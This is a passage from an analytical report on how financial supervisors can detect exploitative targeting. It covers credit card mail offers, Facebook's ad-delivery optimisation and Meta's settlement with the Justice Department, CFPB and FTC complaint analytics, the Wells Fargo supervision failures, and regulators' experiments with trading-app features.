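American banks used to sell most of their credit cards by post, which left a paper copy of every offer. The market research firm Mintel pays about 4,000 households a month to send in the offers they receive, and records each household's education, income, age and composition. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, analysed 1.3 million of these offers from 1999 to 2016, though their main results cover only the years up to 2007, before the financial crisis. They used software to read the scanned letters and record where each term appeared and its type size.

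Issuers put the attractive terms on the front page of their letters. Cash back always appeared there if the card offered it, as did about 90 per cent of zero introductory rates. Only 6 per cent of letters had the late fee on the front page, and only 4 per cent had the penalty interest rate for customers who fell behind.

The terms and design of the card offers varied with the recipient's education, even among households with similar incomes. Compared with people who had not finished high school, people with graduate degrees received offers with late fees about 65 cents lower, on an average of $33, and over-limit fees about $1.18 lower, on an average of $30. They were also 4.8 percentage points less likely to be offered a low introductory rate, and their cards had higher annual fees. Less educated people therefore tended to get cards that were cheap at first and expensive later. Their letters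 were also less likely to mention the late fee on the front page, and the back pages were harder to read.

A difference of 65 cents is tiny, and the letters don't show how often anyone paid the fee. The result is interesting because so many features differed in the same direction, including among offers from a single bank.

An innocent explanation is that people who are short of cash may sensibly choose a card that costs little now and more later, and may also have less education. Ru and Schoar reply that an issuer trying to attract such people would display the later costs clearly. That is not very convincing on its own, because almost any seller puts its worst terms at the back. Their comparison with income is better evidence. Among people with the same education, those with higher incomes were offered higher late fees, and people with better credit scores also got more of the cards with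 later costs. One would expect the opposite if issuers had designed these cards for people short of cash.

Ru and Schoar also looked for offers that were worse than another offer on all 14 of the terms they could measure. A customer who compared the two would never choose the worse one, yet the least educated households received more of these offers than anyone else. They compared offers to similar households in the same year, but not always to the same household, so some of the difference may reflect changes in the market or in a person's credit record.

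One of Ru and Schoar's tests used changes in unemployment insurance. A lender that attracts people who misjudge the cost of borrowing may also attract people who cannot repay. More generous unemployment benefits reduce that risk, so an issuer that profits from borrowers' mistakes should then target those borrowers more aggressively. After a state raised its maximum benefit by at least 10 per cent within a year, the share of offers with low introductory rates rose by about 12 percentage points relative to other states, and late fees rose by 91 cents. The shift towards later costs was larger for less educated households. Ru and Schoar conclude that issuers understood the trade-off between extra fees and extra defaults.

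They also suggest that issuers hid the bad terms deliberately, but the letters cannot establish that. An issuer could have produced the same pattern by mailing many versions to many lists and keeping the most profitable combinations, without anyone there thinking about recipients' education.

### Identical settings, different audiences

On social media, the advertiser no longer decides alone who gets the offer. A lender that advertises on Facebook, which Meta owns, chooses an eligible audience and a budget. Facebook then decides which of those people see the ad. Whenever there is space on someone's screen, it runs an automated auction and scores each competing ad roughly as follows:

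total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

The estimated action rate is Facebook's forecast of how likely a given person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. An ad can therefore win the auction for one person and lose it for another, even if the advertiser would pay the same for both. In the model's terms, the forecast will tend to rise with b, what the person believes the product is worth, whatever its true value v.

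Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by buying a little over $8,500 of ads. In each comparison, they ran the ads at the same time, with the same budget and audience settings, and changed only the content. A bodybuilding ad went to an audience that was more than 75 per cent male, and a cosmetics ad went to one that was more than 90 per cent female.

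The same happened with jobs. When Facebook was optimising for clicks, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was up to 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, and ads for taxi drivers one that was 75 per cent Black. (Facebook does not report race, so the researchers took white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, and inferred race from where the ads appeared.)

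To check whether differences in how men and women responded to the ads explained who was shown them, the researchers made pictures that were 98 per cent transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the image. When the eligible audience was all American adults, ads with invisible "masculine" pictures reached about 60 per cent men, and those with invisible "feminine" pictures about 45 per cent. Viewers could not have caused the difference, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested.

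An advertiser's budget alone can also skew its audience. The same ad's audience was more than 55 per cent men on a very low budget and less than 45 per cent men on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more for women's attention.

The researchers placed the ads themselves, so they could separate the optimiser's behaviour from the advertiser's intent. They knew they had not asked for a male audience, and they had held constant everything else an advertiser controls. An outsider who saw only that a lumber company's ads reached men could not have ruled out that the company wanted men. The researchers also did not need to know what anyone at Facebook intended. But they tested only their own ads, so the percentages do not apply to all job advertising. They also did not measure whether the people who saw an ad were likely to misjudge it.

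### Who sees the worst advertisements

A later panel study, *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023), came closer to that question. Its 132 participants installed a browser extension that recorded the ads on their Facebook feeds for three months. The researchers and their assistants classified more than 32,000 of these ads by hand. They labelled four kinds problematic: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads that Facebook's own rules seemed to prohibit, and ads on sensitive subjects such as gambling and loans. Participants disliked all four more often than ordinary ads.

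About 12 per cent of the ads an average participant saw were problematic, but 36 of the 132 participants received 80 per cent of the deceptive ads. Participants born before 1980 saw more deceptive ads and clickbait than younger ones.

Advertisers were partly responsible, since they included older people in the audiences for deceptive ads more often than for ordinary ones. To isolate Facebook's part, the researchers looked at the ads, about a fifth of the sample, whose advertisers had kept the default settings, which make every American adult eligible. Among these ads, the problematic share was still 7.7 percentage points higher for older participants. The deceptive share was also 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants, though the panel included only 16 of them.

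This pattern is troubling for a conduct supervisor because older people may be more susceptible to scams, and the optimiser seems to have selected them without instructions to do so. It does not yet prove exploitation. Ali and colleagues did not measure whether participants believed the ads or lost money. They also covered only desktop computers, and their category of financial ads ranged from very expensive loans to ordinary savings accounts.

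### Meta's settlement with the Justice Department

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads and settled at once. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. This is a rare case of a public authority supervising an optimising algorithm by measuring its results numerically.

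The system compares the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's settings and has recently seen any ad on Meta, with the people who saw a particular ad. For each demographic group, Meta calculates the group's share of all ads shown to the eligible audience over the past 30 days and its share of the times this ad was shown. The gap, which the settlement calls variance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares. If men received 45 per cent of all ads but 60 per cent of the showings of this one, women's share would fall from 55 to 40 per cent, and the gap would be (15 + 15) / 2 = 15 per cent. To close it, Meta would have to move 15 in every 100 showings from men to women.

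While an ad runs, the system measures the gap repeatedly and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to shrink it. Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The settlement did not require every ad to comply. It set the minimum share of housing ads that must stay within each limit, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

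| Largest gap allowed | Ads shown at least 300 times | Ads shown at least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy, verified the results. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse totals for each housing ad shown at least 300 times. As Imana and colleagues explain, Guidehouse recalculated the gaps from these totals, then compared the results with Meta's figures and with the targets. This would catch arithmetic mistakes, but not a wrong count of who had seen the ads. Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and bought no test ads.

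Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads for things like golf and hair products, and declared one ad in each pair to be about housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the gap was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. The researchers did not know the true eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the system on. Those ads were therefore bound to look fairly close to the target. Still, very different ads ended up with similar audiences, which suggests that the system works.

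The system worked much less well for credit ads. Meta had voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads, without committing to the housing thresholds. When the researchers reran the hair-product ad and declared it a credit or job ad, Black users made up 55 to 60 per cent of its audience, compared with 43 to 44 per cent when they declared it a housing ad and 60 to 65 per cent without the system. They estimated the target share at 42 per cent. They repeated the test on only three audiences, but a supervisor should not assume that the system will work as well without a binding target.

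The numerical target also has gaps. Imana and colleagues point out that it counts showings rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. It also gives every ad equal weight, no matter how often each is shown. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all showings. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers had no evidence that Meta had done this.

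Meta can also close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to more people in the other. In the tests, ads run with the system on reached about 10 per cent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid about 12 per cent more for each person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it.

Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. The system was still in use in July 2025, when *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) described it as applying to any ad that an advertiser labels as housing, employment or credit. The last of the five Guidehouse reports on the department's case page dates from late 2024, and prosecutors last changed their own page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), in January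 2025. These records do not show whether Meta met the targets after 2024 or what it has done since oversight ended. Regulators now have less leverage to demand binding thresholds for credit, because the main federal rule on lending discrimination no longer includes an effects test.

### What the records leave out

Unequal delivery can be harmless, as when cosmetics ads mostly reach women, and an ad for debt advice ought to reach people in debt more often than others. Equal delivery can also be the wrong goal. The Justice Department wanted everyone to have a fair chance of seeing ads for housing, which is a good thing to be offered. But showing a terrible loan equally to people who understand it and people who don't would still harm people. A conduct supervisor therefore has to judge the product before it can interpret who saw the offer. It also needs some measure of susceptibility, which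 is harder to obtain than sex or age.

Public ad archives often omit the most useful details, such as whom the advertiser selected. The panel researchers could retrieve many of the targeting settings, but about a quarter of the ads used custom audiences, such as uploaded lists of phone numbers, and only the advertiser knows who is on those. Advertisers can also ask the platform to find people who resemble those on an existing list. If a lender uploaded a list of its most profitable borrowers, and they were profitable because they kept paying late fees, the platform might find more people like them even though nobody had mentioned late fees.

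An archive can also give a false impression of which ads are running. A Reuters investigation, summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), found that Meta had reduced the number of scam ads appearing in searches of its public Ad Library while barely reducing the total number. Meta replied that any removals came from genuine enforcement.

It is also becoming harder to know who wrote an ad. Meta's AI now edits some ads, and since 30 October 2026 the company's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for the changes, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. A lender may be held responsible for a sentence none of its staff wrote, so a supervisor needs the version customers saw as well as the one the lender submitted.

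Emails, app notifications and chatbot replies leave no public record, so outsiders see them only if the recipient passes them on. A panel could collect these messages much as Mintel collects letters, but it would pick up few rare ones. If a lender's software made a harmful offer to one household in a thousand, a panel of 4,000 households would contain about four recipients. To find the rest, a supervisor would have to order the lender to hand over its log of who was sent what, including the people who ignored the offer. Many firms may not keep such a log.

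## Complaints and whistleblower reports

Supervisors can also learn about bad offers from the customers who received them. Complaint analytics means counting, classifying and comparing complaints to find firms or practices that need examination. It is cheap and covers every product at once, but it works only if customers notice that something went wrong.

### From complaint to examination

To file a complaint, customers choose a product and an issue from lists on the CFPB's form and can describe what happened in their own words. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the agency received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90 per cent of them to the companies concerned, nearly always within a day. A company has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it needs longer. It then records whether it gave the customer money, some other relief such as a corrected record,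 or only an explanation.

Next, the supervisor classifies the complaints. Customers do some of this themselves by choosing categories from a list, but the list has no entry for a new practice, so a person or a program has to read the text. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites studies in which certain language models sorted complaints well without worked examples, and others in which relevant examples improved the results. The models do less well on some specific problems. In *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge* (2026), untuned models used to detect identity theft in CFPB complaints reached an average precision of 0.606, where 1 would be perfect. Exploitation is probably harder to detect, because its victims are less likely than victims of identity theft to know what to call it.

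A classifier may also respond to how people write instead of what happened to them. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of automated decisions on bank complaints, used a language model to change the facts of a complaint while keeping the writer's tone, spelling and grammar. One edit multiplied every dollar amount by ten. A supervisor could test its own classifier this way, and also by changing the style while keeping the facts.

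The third step is to turn complaint counts into rates. Suppose a card issuer with 2 million accounts receives 400 complaints, and another with 100,000 accounts receives 60. The second issuer has fewer complaints but three times the rate, at 60 per 100,000 accounts against 20. The CFPB similarly compares states by complaints per resident, and found the highest rate in Georgia and the lowest in Vermont. For a single lender, the number of accounts is a better base than the population.

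The supervisor then compares each firm with similar ones, since a lender to people in financial trouble will normally get more complaints than a bank for the wealthy. A small firm's complaint rate can be high by chance. If the usual rate is 20 per 100,000 accounts, a firm with 5,000 accounts should expect one complaint, but it will get three or more about one time in twelve. Comparison also fails if the whole industry does the same thing, because no firm stands out.

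Finally, analysts refer the unusual firms to examiners, who can read the complaints in full and test the underlying transactions. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* describes the CFPB's database as an early warning system of this kind.

The CFPB has disclosed that machine learning plays some part in choosing whom to examine, but little else. Its performance report for 2023 mentioned using artificial intelligence "within the supervisory prioritization process". NAFCU, the credit unions' trade association, objected in a letter to the agency's director, *Supervisory Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that the CFPB had not explained what its models did, what data they used, what they produced or whether it applied them to complaints. NAFCU found hints in a contractor's press release and in a 2020 contract for software to handle growing complaint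 volumes.

NAFCU represents firms that the CFPB examines, so it had an interest in learning how to avoid scrutiny. A supervisor has some reason to keep the details of its scoring model private, because a firm that knew which complaints raised its score could settle those first. But then outsiders cannot check whether the model overlooks people who rarely complain.

### How many victims complain

Measuring how many victims stay silent requires knowing who the victims were, which complaints alone don't show. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace*, Raval (2018), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), identified the victims in nine consumer protection cases from the companies' own customer records. Raval compared those records with complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools reports from the FTC, the CFPB, state agencies and the Better Business Bureaus, which are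 private complaint bodies.

| Case | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (company not disclosed) | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | $40–90 |
| Ideal (payday loan applicants) | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.70 | $30–40 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 | $90 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 | $60 |
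| Platinum (payday loan applicants) | 69,576 | 510 | 7.3 | $110 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,361 | 322 | 28.3 | $2,200 |
| Guidance (business coaching) | 6,696 | 193 | 28.8 | $1,600–8,000 |
| PHLG (money transfers in scams) | 2,641 | 289 | 109.4 | $500 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

In Case B, about one victim in 2,900 complained, and in the Ideal case about one in 1,400. Based on the average losses shown, Case B cost its victims between $500 million and $1.1 billion in total but produced only 4,271 complaints. MoneyNow took about $5 million and produced 259 complaints.

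These rates may be too optimistic, because Raval included only companies that had drawn at least 150 complaints and that the authorities had already acted against. The sample therefore excluded any scheme that nobody complained about.

### Which communities complain less

Raval did not match complaints to victims person by person, but compared 28,604 postcode areas using census data. For each area and company, Raval modelled the number of victims per resident and the number of complaints per resident together. A characteristic such as average income could affect both. If β_V is its effect on the victim rate and β_C its effect on the complaint rate, then raising the characteristic by an amount Δ multiplies the ratio of complaints to victims by

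exp((β_C − β_V) × Δ).

If the two effects are equal, the multiplier is 1, and any extra complaints reflect extra victims. A multiplier below 1 means people complain less than would be expected from their losses.

With income, education, age and other characteristics held constant, the ratio was 61 per cent lower in an area where all residents were Black than in one where none were. The equivalent figure for Hispanic residents was 43 per cent. The pattern held in most of the nine cases, but it was statistically significant in only six for Black residents and five for Hispanic residents. Doubling an area's median income raised the ratio by 31 per cent. The estimated effect of a college education was small and could have been due to chance.

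A supervisor who looked only at complaints would underestimate the harm in majority-Black areas. In the Platinum case, for example, people in these areas were 185 per cent more likely than average to be victims, but only 42 per cent more likely to complain.

Raval tested whether lack of information explained the gap. If it did, the gap should have been smaller in cases with large losses, because people who lose thousands of dollars almost certainly notice and have good reason to find out where to complain. It was not smaller for Black communities, where the ratio fell by 80 per cent in those cases and by 52 per cent in cases with small losses. Distrust of government did not explain the gap well either, since the same gap appeared in complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus. Raval thought that lower trust in other people, or a feeling of exclusion from society, might explain it, but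 the evidence for this is limited.

A supervisor can partly correct for the gap by giving more weight to complaints from areas that complain less. Raval calculated that complaints from majority-Black areas should count about twice as much as those from a typical area. But the weights come from nine fraud cases, and they may not suit the CFPB. In *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers*, Raval (2019) found that heavily Black and college-educated areas complained to the CFPB at much higher rates, relative to other areas, than they did to the FTC. Weighting also cannot help in areas where nobody complained.

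### A simpler form

Some people give up because complaining is a nuisance. On 22 October 2020, the FTC replaced a seven-step online form with a two-step one and let people tell their story at the start instead of in the sixth step. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, compared complaints just before and after the change and found that completed online complaints rose by 28 per cent in the following month.

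The new form increased complaints entirely by getting people to finish ones they would previously have abandoned. These people already knew or suspected that something was wrong. The form did not bring more visitors to the site. The largest increases were in reports of telemarketing and impostor scams, which many people recognise without losing money. The gap between white and minority consumers did not close. If anything, Black and Latino consumers increased their complaints by less than white and Asian consumers did.

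Even if complaints in Case B had also risen by 28 per cent, there would have been only about 5,500, or one for every 2,250 victims. A simpler complaint form is worth having, but most underreporting has other causes.

### Customers who never find out

Raval (2019) sets out the steps between harm and complaint. The customer must first realise that something went wrong. They may then complain to the company, and if it solves the problem they usually stop there. Otherwise they have to know which agency to contact and decide that complaining is worth the time. Many never realise that something went wrong, because they don't check their bank statements or cannot judge what they bought, as with a herbal remedy. People who lose money in a pyramid scheme may blame their own lack of ability.

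That first step, the customer realising they lost out, matters a great deal for detecting exploitation. Suppose two products each harm 10,000 customers, and one in twenty of those who realise it complains to a public body. Grosz and Raval cite a survey in which about that share of fraud victims did so. If 80 per cent of the first product's customers realise they lost out, the supervisor receives 400 complaints. If only 5 per cent of the second product's customers do, it receives 25. Judged by complaints alone, the second product would appear one-sixteenth as harmful as the first.

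Customers who still overrate a product have no reason to complain about it. Complaint analytics is therefore least effective at detecting the most profitable exploitation, in which customers never discover their mistake. Customers who do discover it may blame their own carelessness, especially if the firm relied on a bias such as overconfidence about paying off a credit card.

Customers discover some exploitation themselves, such as when an unexpected fee shows them that a product was worse than it seemed. The CFPB receives many complaints about overdraft fees and fine print in card rewards. A cluster of such complaints is a good reason to examine a firm, but a lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that it treats customers well. Many firms still rely on complaint counts to monitor their customers' outcomes.

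### What examiners knew about Wells Fargo

Employees can report a practice that customers have not noticed. Staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, did so for years. Under a programme called "Going for Gr-Eight", the bank wanted each household to hold eight of its products. Employees under pressure to meet their sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge and sometimes forged signatures. The case shows what can happen when a supervisor receives warnings and does not follow them up, although it was not exploitative targeting, because the bank had not made those customers an offer that they could misjudge.

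The bank's main supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Treasury's inspector general, who audits the OCC, reported in *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020) that an OCC examiner read a summary of reports to the bank's ethics hotline in December 2009. The summary listed 521 alleged sales violations so far that year.

On 13 January 2010, OCC examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, the executive in charge of Wells Fargo's branches, about 700 whistleblower cases concerning staff who had cheated the incentive scheme. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints and that the bank investigated them. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that examiners then looked for the cause or required the bank to analyse it.

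Tolstedt's answer could explain why many people reported problems, but not why so many of the reports led to someone leaving the bank. By the end of 2009 the bank had recorded 667 such cases and 242 related dismissals and resignations, more than one for every three cases. A simple next step would have been to ask some of the customers involved whether they had wanted the accounts.

The examiners mostly reviewed the bank's procedures. In July 2010 they read 14 hotline reports of various kinds and found no problems with how the bank had handled them. The bank had received 1,783 reports in the previous quarter. For 2011 the OCC planned a 66-day review of pay below executive level, then replaced it with a 20-day review of how the bank's own auditors covered pay. In 2013 examiners reviewed branch incentives at a "high level" and found nothing that would encourage aggressive selling, but they did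 not test any of the allegations. The OCC's reviewers found no in-depth testing of these controls from 2011 to 2014.

The Los Angeles Times described the sales pressure and false accounts in late 2013. The OCC first examined the bank's oversight of sales practices in February 2015, five years after the meeting with Tolstedt. In September 2016 the OCC fined the bank $35 million, and the CFPB fined it $100 million.

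Examiners gave the inspector general several reasons for the delay. They were short of staff and busy with the aftermath of the financial crisis. They had treated sales practices as low-risk because deposit accounts do not cause banks to fail. They also trusted the bank's reputation and found its managers' explanations reasonable and "unrehearsed". When they heard that the bank had dismissed 30 people, they considered the number insignificant among some 200,000 employees. The OCC later alleged that the branch division had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct. Wells Fargo has admitted that some of its managers played down the problem to examiners in 2015, but that cannot explain what happened in 2010.

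Between March 2012 and September 2016, OCC examiners received 14 whistleblower cases about the bank's sales practices, but eight of them had no documentation in the examiners' filing system. The OCC has since set up a single office to track such reports and told examiners to analyse complaints and whistleblower cases at least once a year.

### Template letters, credit repair and AI

The CFPB now receives so many complaints that real signals are hard to pick out. It received 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 6,635,400 in 2025, nearly nineteen times as many. Credit reports accounted for 88 per cent of the 2025 total and payday loans for only 3,513 complaints, so a supervisor who ranked products by complaint volume would hardly notice payday loans.

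The CFPB attributes the growth partly to credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit reports and use the complaint system to do it. It also blames social media personalities who urge followers to complain, and AI tools that can act on a person's behalf. The agency said in June 2026 that it could not rely on the data to reflect consumers' actual experiences unless it fixed these problems.

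In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, McKenna (2026) compared 3.8 million published complaints with one another. Three in five complaints from 2025 matched another word for word, and copies of 204 letters made up a quarter of all complaints published since 2015. McKenna writes an industry blog on fraud and prepared the analysis with an AI model, so the figures may be inexact.

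A copied letter may still be true, because someone with a real error on their credit report may use a template. Companies told the CFPB they suspected fraud in about 469,800 of the complaints it sent them in 2025, or 8 per cent. One credit bureau made more than 90 per cent of these reports, which suggests companies apply very different standards. Companies gave non-monetary relief, such as a correction, in 40 per cent of credit reporting complaints. Many of those complaints presumably had merit, though a bureau may sometimes find it easier to delete an entry than to investigate it.

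Language models make copied complaints harder to spot because they can word the same complaint in many ways. They can also help people who struggle to write a clear letter. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 CFPB complaints from January 2022 to August 2024 for signs that a language model had helped write them. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* cites Sang and Bae's finding that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints, and that these differ measurably in style from other complaints.

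A supervisor should not discard complaints just because a machine wrote them. It can group near-identical texts, check that each complainant is a real customer, and analyse credit reporting complaints separately so that they don't obscure the rest. The facts in a complaint, such as the fee charged and the date, are more useful for detecting exploitation than the wording, and the supervisor can check them against the firm's records.

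### The CFPB since 2025

In February 2025, the CFPB's acting director ordered staff to stop work, and the agency began cancelling contracts. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), by the inspector general for the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, reports that the CFPB sent a termination notice to the contractor that maintained its complaint database, and that the system did not pass complaints on to companies from 11 to 27 February. Staff discovered this only when they returned to work on 3 March. The disruption contributed to a backlog of about 16,400 complaints that needed manual routing.

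In June 2026, about 17,100 complaints needed manual routing, and some 3,800 of them had waited more than 30 days. That month the CFPB redefined its backlog to include only complaints older than 30 days, and this change alone reduced the official figure from 17,100 to 3,800. The new definition is reasonable, since a newly arrived complaint is not late, but the two figures are not comparable. Both are small compared with the 897,000 complaints that arrived in June, most of which the system routes automatically.

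The larger loss is in follow-up after complaints are routed. The CFPB completed 200 examinations in 2024, but none between the February 2025 orders and October 2025, and it planned 64 for 2026. Examiners also carried out regular monitoring between examinations 559 times in 2024, and had not resumed it by January 2026. Companies still answer individual complaints, but far fewer examiners are available to investigate a pattern. The agency has also proposed cutting the team that handles complaints by 40 per cent from its size in early 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

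Complaining to the CFPB has also become harder. Since 4 February 2026, the agency has warned people on its complaint form not to complain about a credit report unless they have first disputed it with the credit bureau. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2026) objected that people must also agree to "legally dubious" statements about their eligibility, and that the notices go beyond credit reporting. The FTC's experience with its simpler form suggests that such obstacles will deter some people with real problems. Credit repair firms, which file complaints as a business, will probably learn to get past them.

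On 14 August 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the text of complaints, which it considered one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The agency saw little public benefit in publishing them and thought they could mislead readers and unfairly damage companies' reputations (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026, *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations*). The CFPB can still read the complaints, but outside researchers will have no new texts to search for practices the agency has missed, or to check how many complaints are copies.

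## Experiments by supervisors and firms' own test records

People who trade more because an app keeps sending them notifications have nothing obvious to complain about, and most won't know that the notifications made a difference. A supervisor or a firm can detect the effect with an experiment that assigns people at random to two versions of the app. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference in behaviour beyond chance comes from the design.

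Supervisors can build a design themselves and test it on volunteers to see how people tend to react. They can also obtain the results of A/B tests that a firm ran on its own customers, which show how those customers reacted, what the firm learned and what it did next.

### Mock trading apps

The FCA and Canada's Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) have each tested trading apps on volunteers. Many trading apps award points, rank their users or send frequent alerts. Regulators worry that these features make people trade too much. Frequent traders tend to earn less, partly because of fees.

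Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues built a mock trading app for the FCA and recruited 9,140 people from an online panel (*Digital engagement practices*, 2024). Each received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, to divide among six companies' shares and three funds. For the next five minutes they could trade, or earn 1p at a time by copying out short strings of letters and numbers. Each trade after the initial allocation cost 2 per cent of its value, and nobody could predict the prices. The best strategy was therefore to invest everything at the start, make no further trades and spend the five minutes copying.

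Participants saw either a plain app or one with a single extra feature:

| Feature | What participants saw | Change in number of trades |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | A message about price movements every 15 seconds | 11% more |
| Points and prize draw | A 70% chance of points for each purchase, with more points giving a better chance of winning £10 | 12% more |
| Flashing prices | Prices that flickered green when they rose and red when they fell | No significant change |
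| Leaderboard | A ranking of traders by their returns | No significant change |

People with the plain app made 13.6 trades on average, and notifications and the prize draw each added about one and a half. The prize draw had this effect even though a participant's chance of winning was worth only about 0.1p. Both features also raised the share of trades in the riskiest investments, from 36 per cent to 39.5 per cent with notifications and 38 per cent with the prize draw, but final portfolios were no riskier overall. All four features distracted people from the copying task, reducing their earnings from it by between 8 and 25 per cent.

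The leaderboard made people with low financial literacy trade significantly more, although it had no significant effect on participants as a whole. Flashing prices also affected this group more than others. Notifications and the prize draw increased women's trading more than men's. Participants under 35 ended up with riskier portfolios under every feature except flashing prices. The researchers made many such comparisons but corrected for this only in their main results, so a few of these differences may be due to chance. The literacy result is more convincing than the rest because it held up when they adjusted for age and gender.

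Low financial literacy is a rough measure of susceptibility, so this is close to the evidence a conduct supervisor needs. But Gathergood and colleagues assigned the features at random, so their experiment shows who is susceptible to a leaderboard, not whom a firm would choose to show one to. An optimiser that picked features for each user could find the same people from their trading, without measuring their literacy.

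The OSC had found a larger effect two years earlier. In its *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), 2,430 Canadians each invested $10,000 of play money in six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. One group earned points for every trade, worth about a twelfth of a cent, and made 39 per cent more trades than people who saw a plain app. Another group saw a list of the most-traded stocks. They did not trade more, but the listed stocks' share of their trading rose from 44 to 50 per cent.

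Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the Canadian effect was larger because participants there paid no fees. If so, the effect is also harder to call harmful, because a trade that costs nothing and earns a twelfth of a cent is not clearly a mistake.

The OSC's second experiment, *Gamification Revisited*, had 3,509 participants. The researchers expected a leaderboard to increase trading, but it reduced the number of trades by 14 per cent. People near the top and bottom of the ranking traded less than those in the middle. Two other features changed what people traded. A feed of other users' posts raised the share of trading in promoted stocks by 12 per cent, and the option to copy a successful trader raised it by 18 per cent.

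The same kinds of feature can also help investors. In the OSC's third experiment, four game-like features led people to spread their money more widely. The experiment involved over 4,000 Canadians, according to Mondo Visione's *Ontario Securities Commission Publishes Research On Using Gamification To Improve Investor Outcomes*, and TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator's study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour* reports an improvement of 3.5 to 4.5 per cent. A supervisor therefore can't judge a feature by its name, and a ban on leaderboards or points would remove some useful features.

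### Small stakes and short sessions

The British participants had 50p at stake, and the Canadians in the 2022 experiment could earn at most $1.70 on top of a fixed payment of about a dollar. People may take risks with such sums that they would not take with their savings. A session of five or twelve minutes also cannot show whether users form a habit or start to ignore notifications after a week. The experiments are good evidence that some features can change behaviour, but the percentages probably don't carry over to real apps.

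The short session also limited what the FCA could learn about losses from its experiment. Gathergood and colleagues found no significant effect of any feature on returns. Each extra trade lowered a participant's return by about 0.1 percentage points, while random price movements gave returns a standard deviation of nearly 29 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of one and a half extra trades on returns, the researchers would have needed over half a million people in each group, but they had about 1,800. The finding therefore does not show that the features were harmless.

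Customer records show how people behave with their own money, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of an app's design. *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025) compared British trading apps that used many engagement features with apps that used few. The median user of a feature-heavy app made seven times as many trades. After adjusting for demographics, users of those apps were 4.8 percentage points more likely to lose more than 2 per cent of their income. But nearly all of the difference in returns came from cryptoassets and contracts for difference, which only the feature-heavy apps sold. The features may have drawn customers into these products, or the apps may have attracted people who already wanted them.

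A firm's own A/B tests can combine random assignment with real money and months of data, and the OSC urged regulators to obtain them. They are also better evidence than a firm's assurances. When the FCA reviewed trading apps in 2025, every firm showed it knew it should use notifications and similar features responsibly, but that is little evidence of how the features affected customers. In Ontario, a compliance review found online dealers, robo-advisers and crypto platforms using troubling features to drive trading, according to Investment Executive's *OSC flags concerns with firms' digital tactics*.

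### Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers

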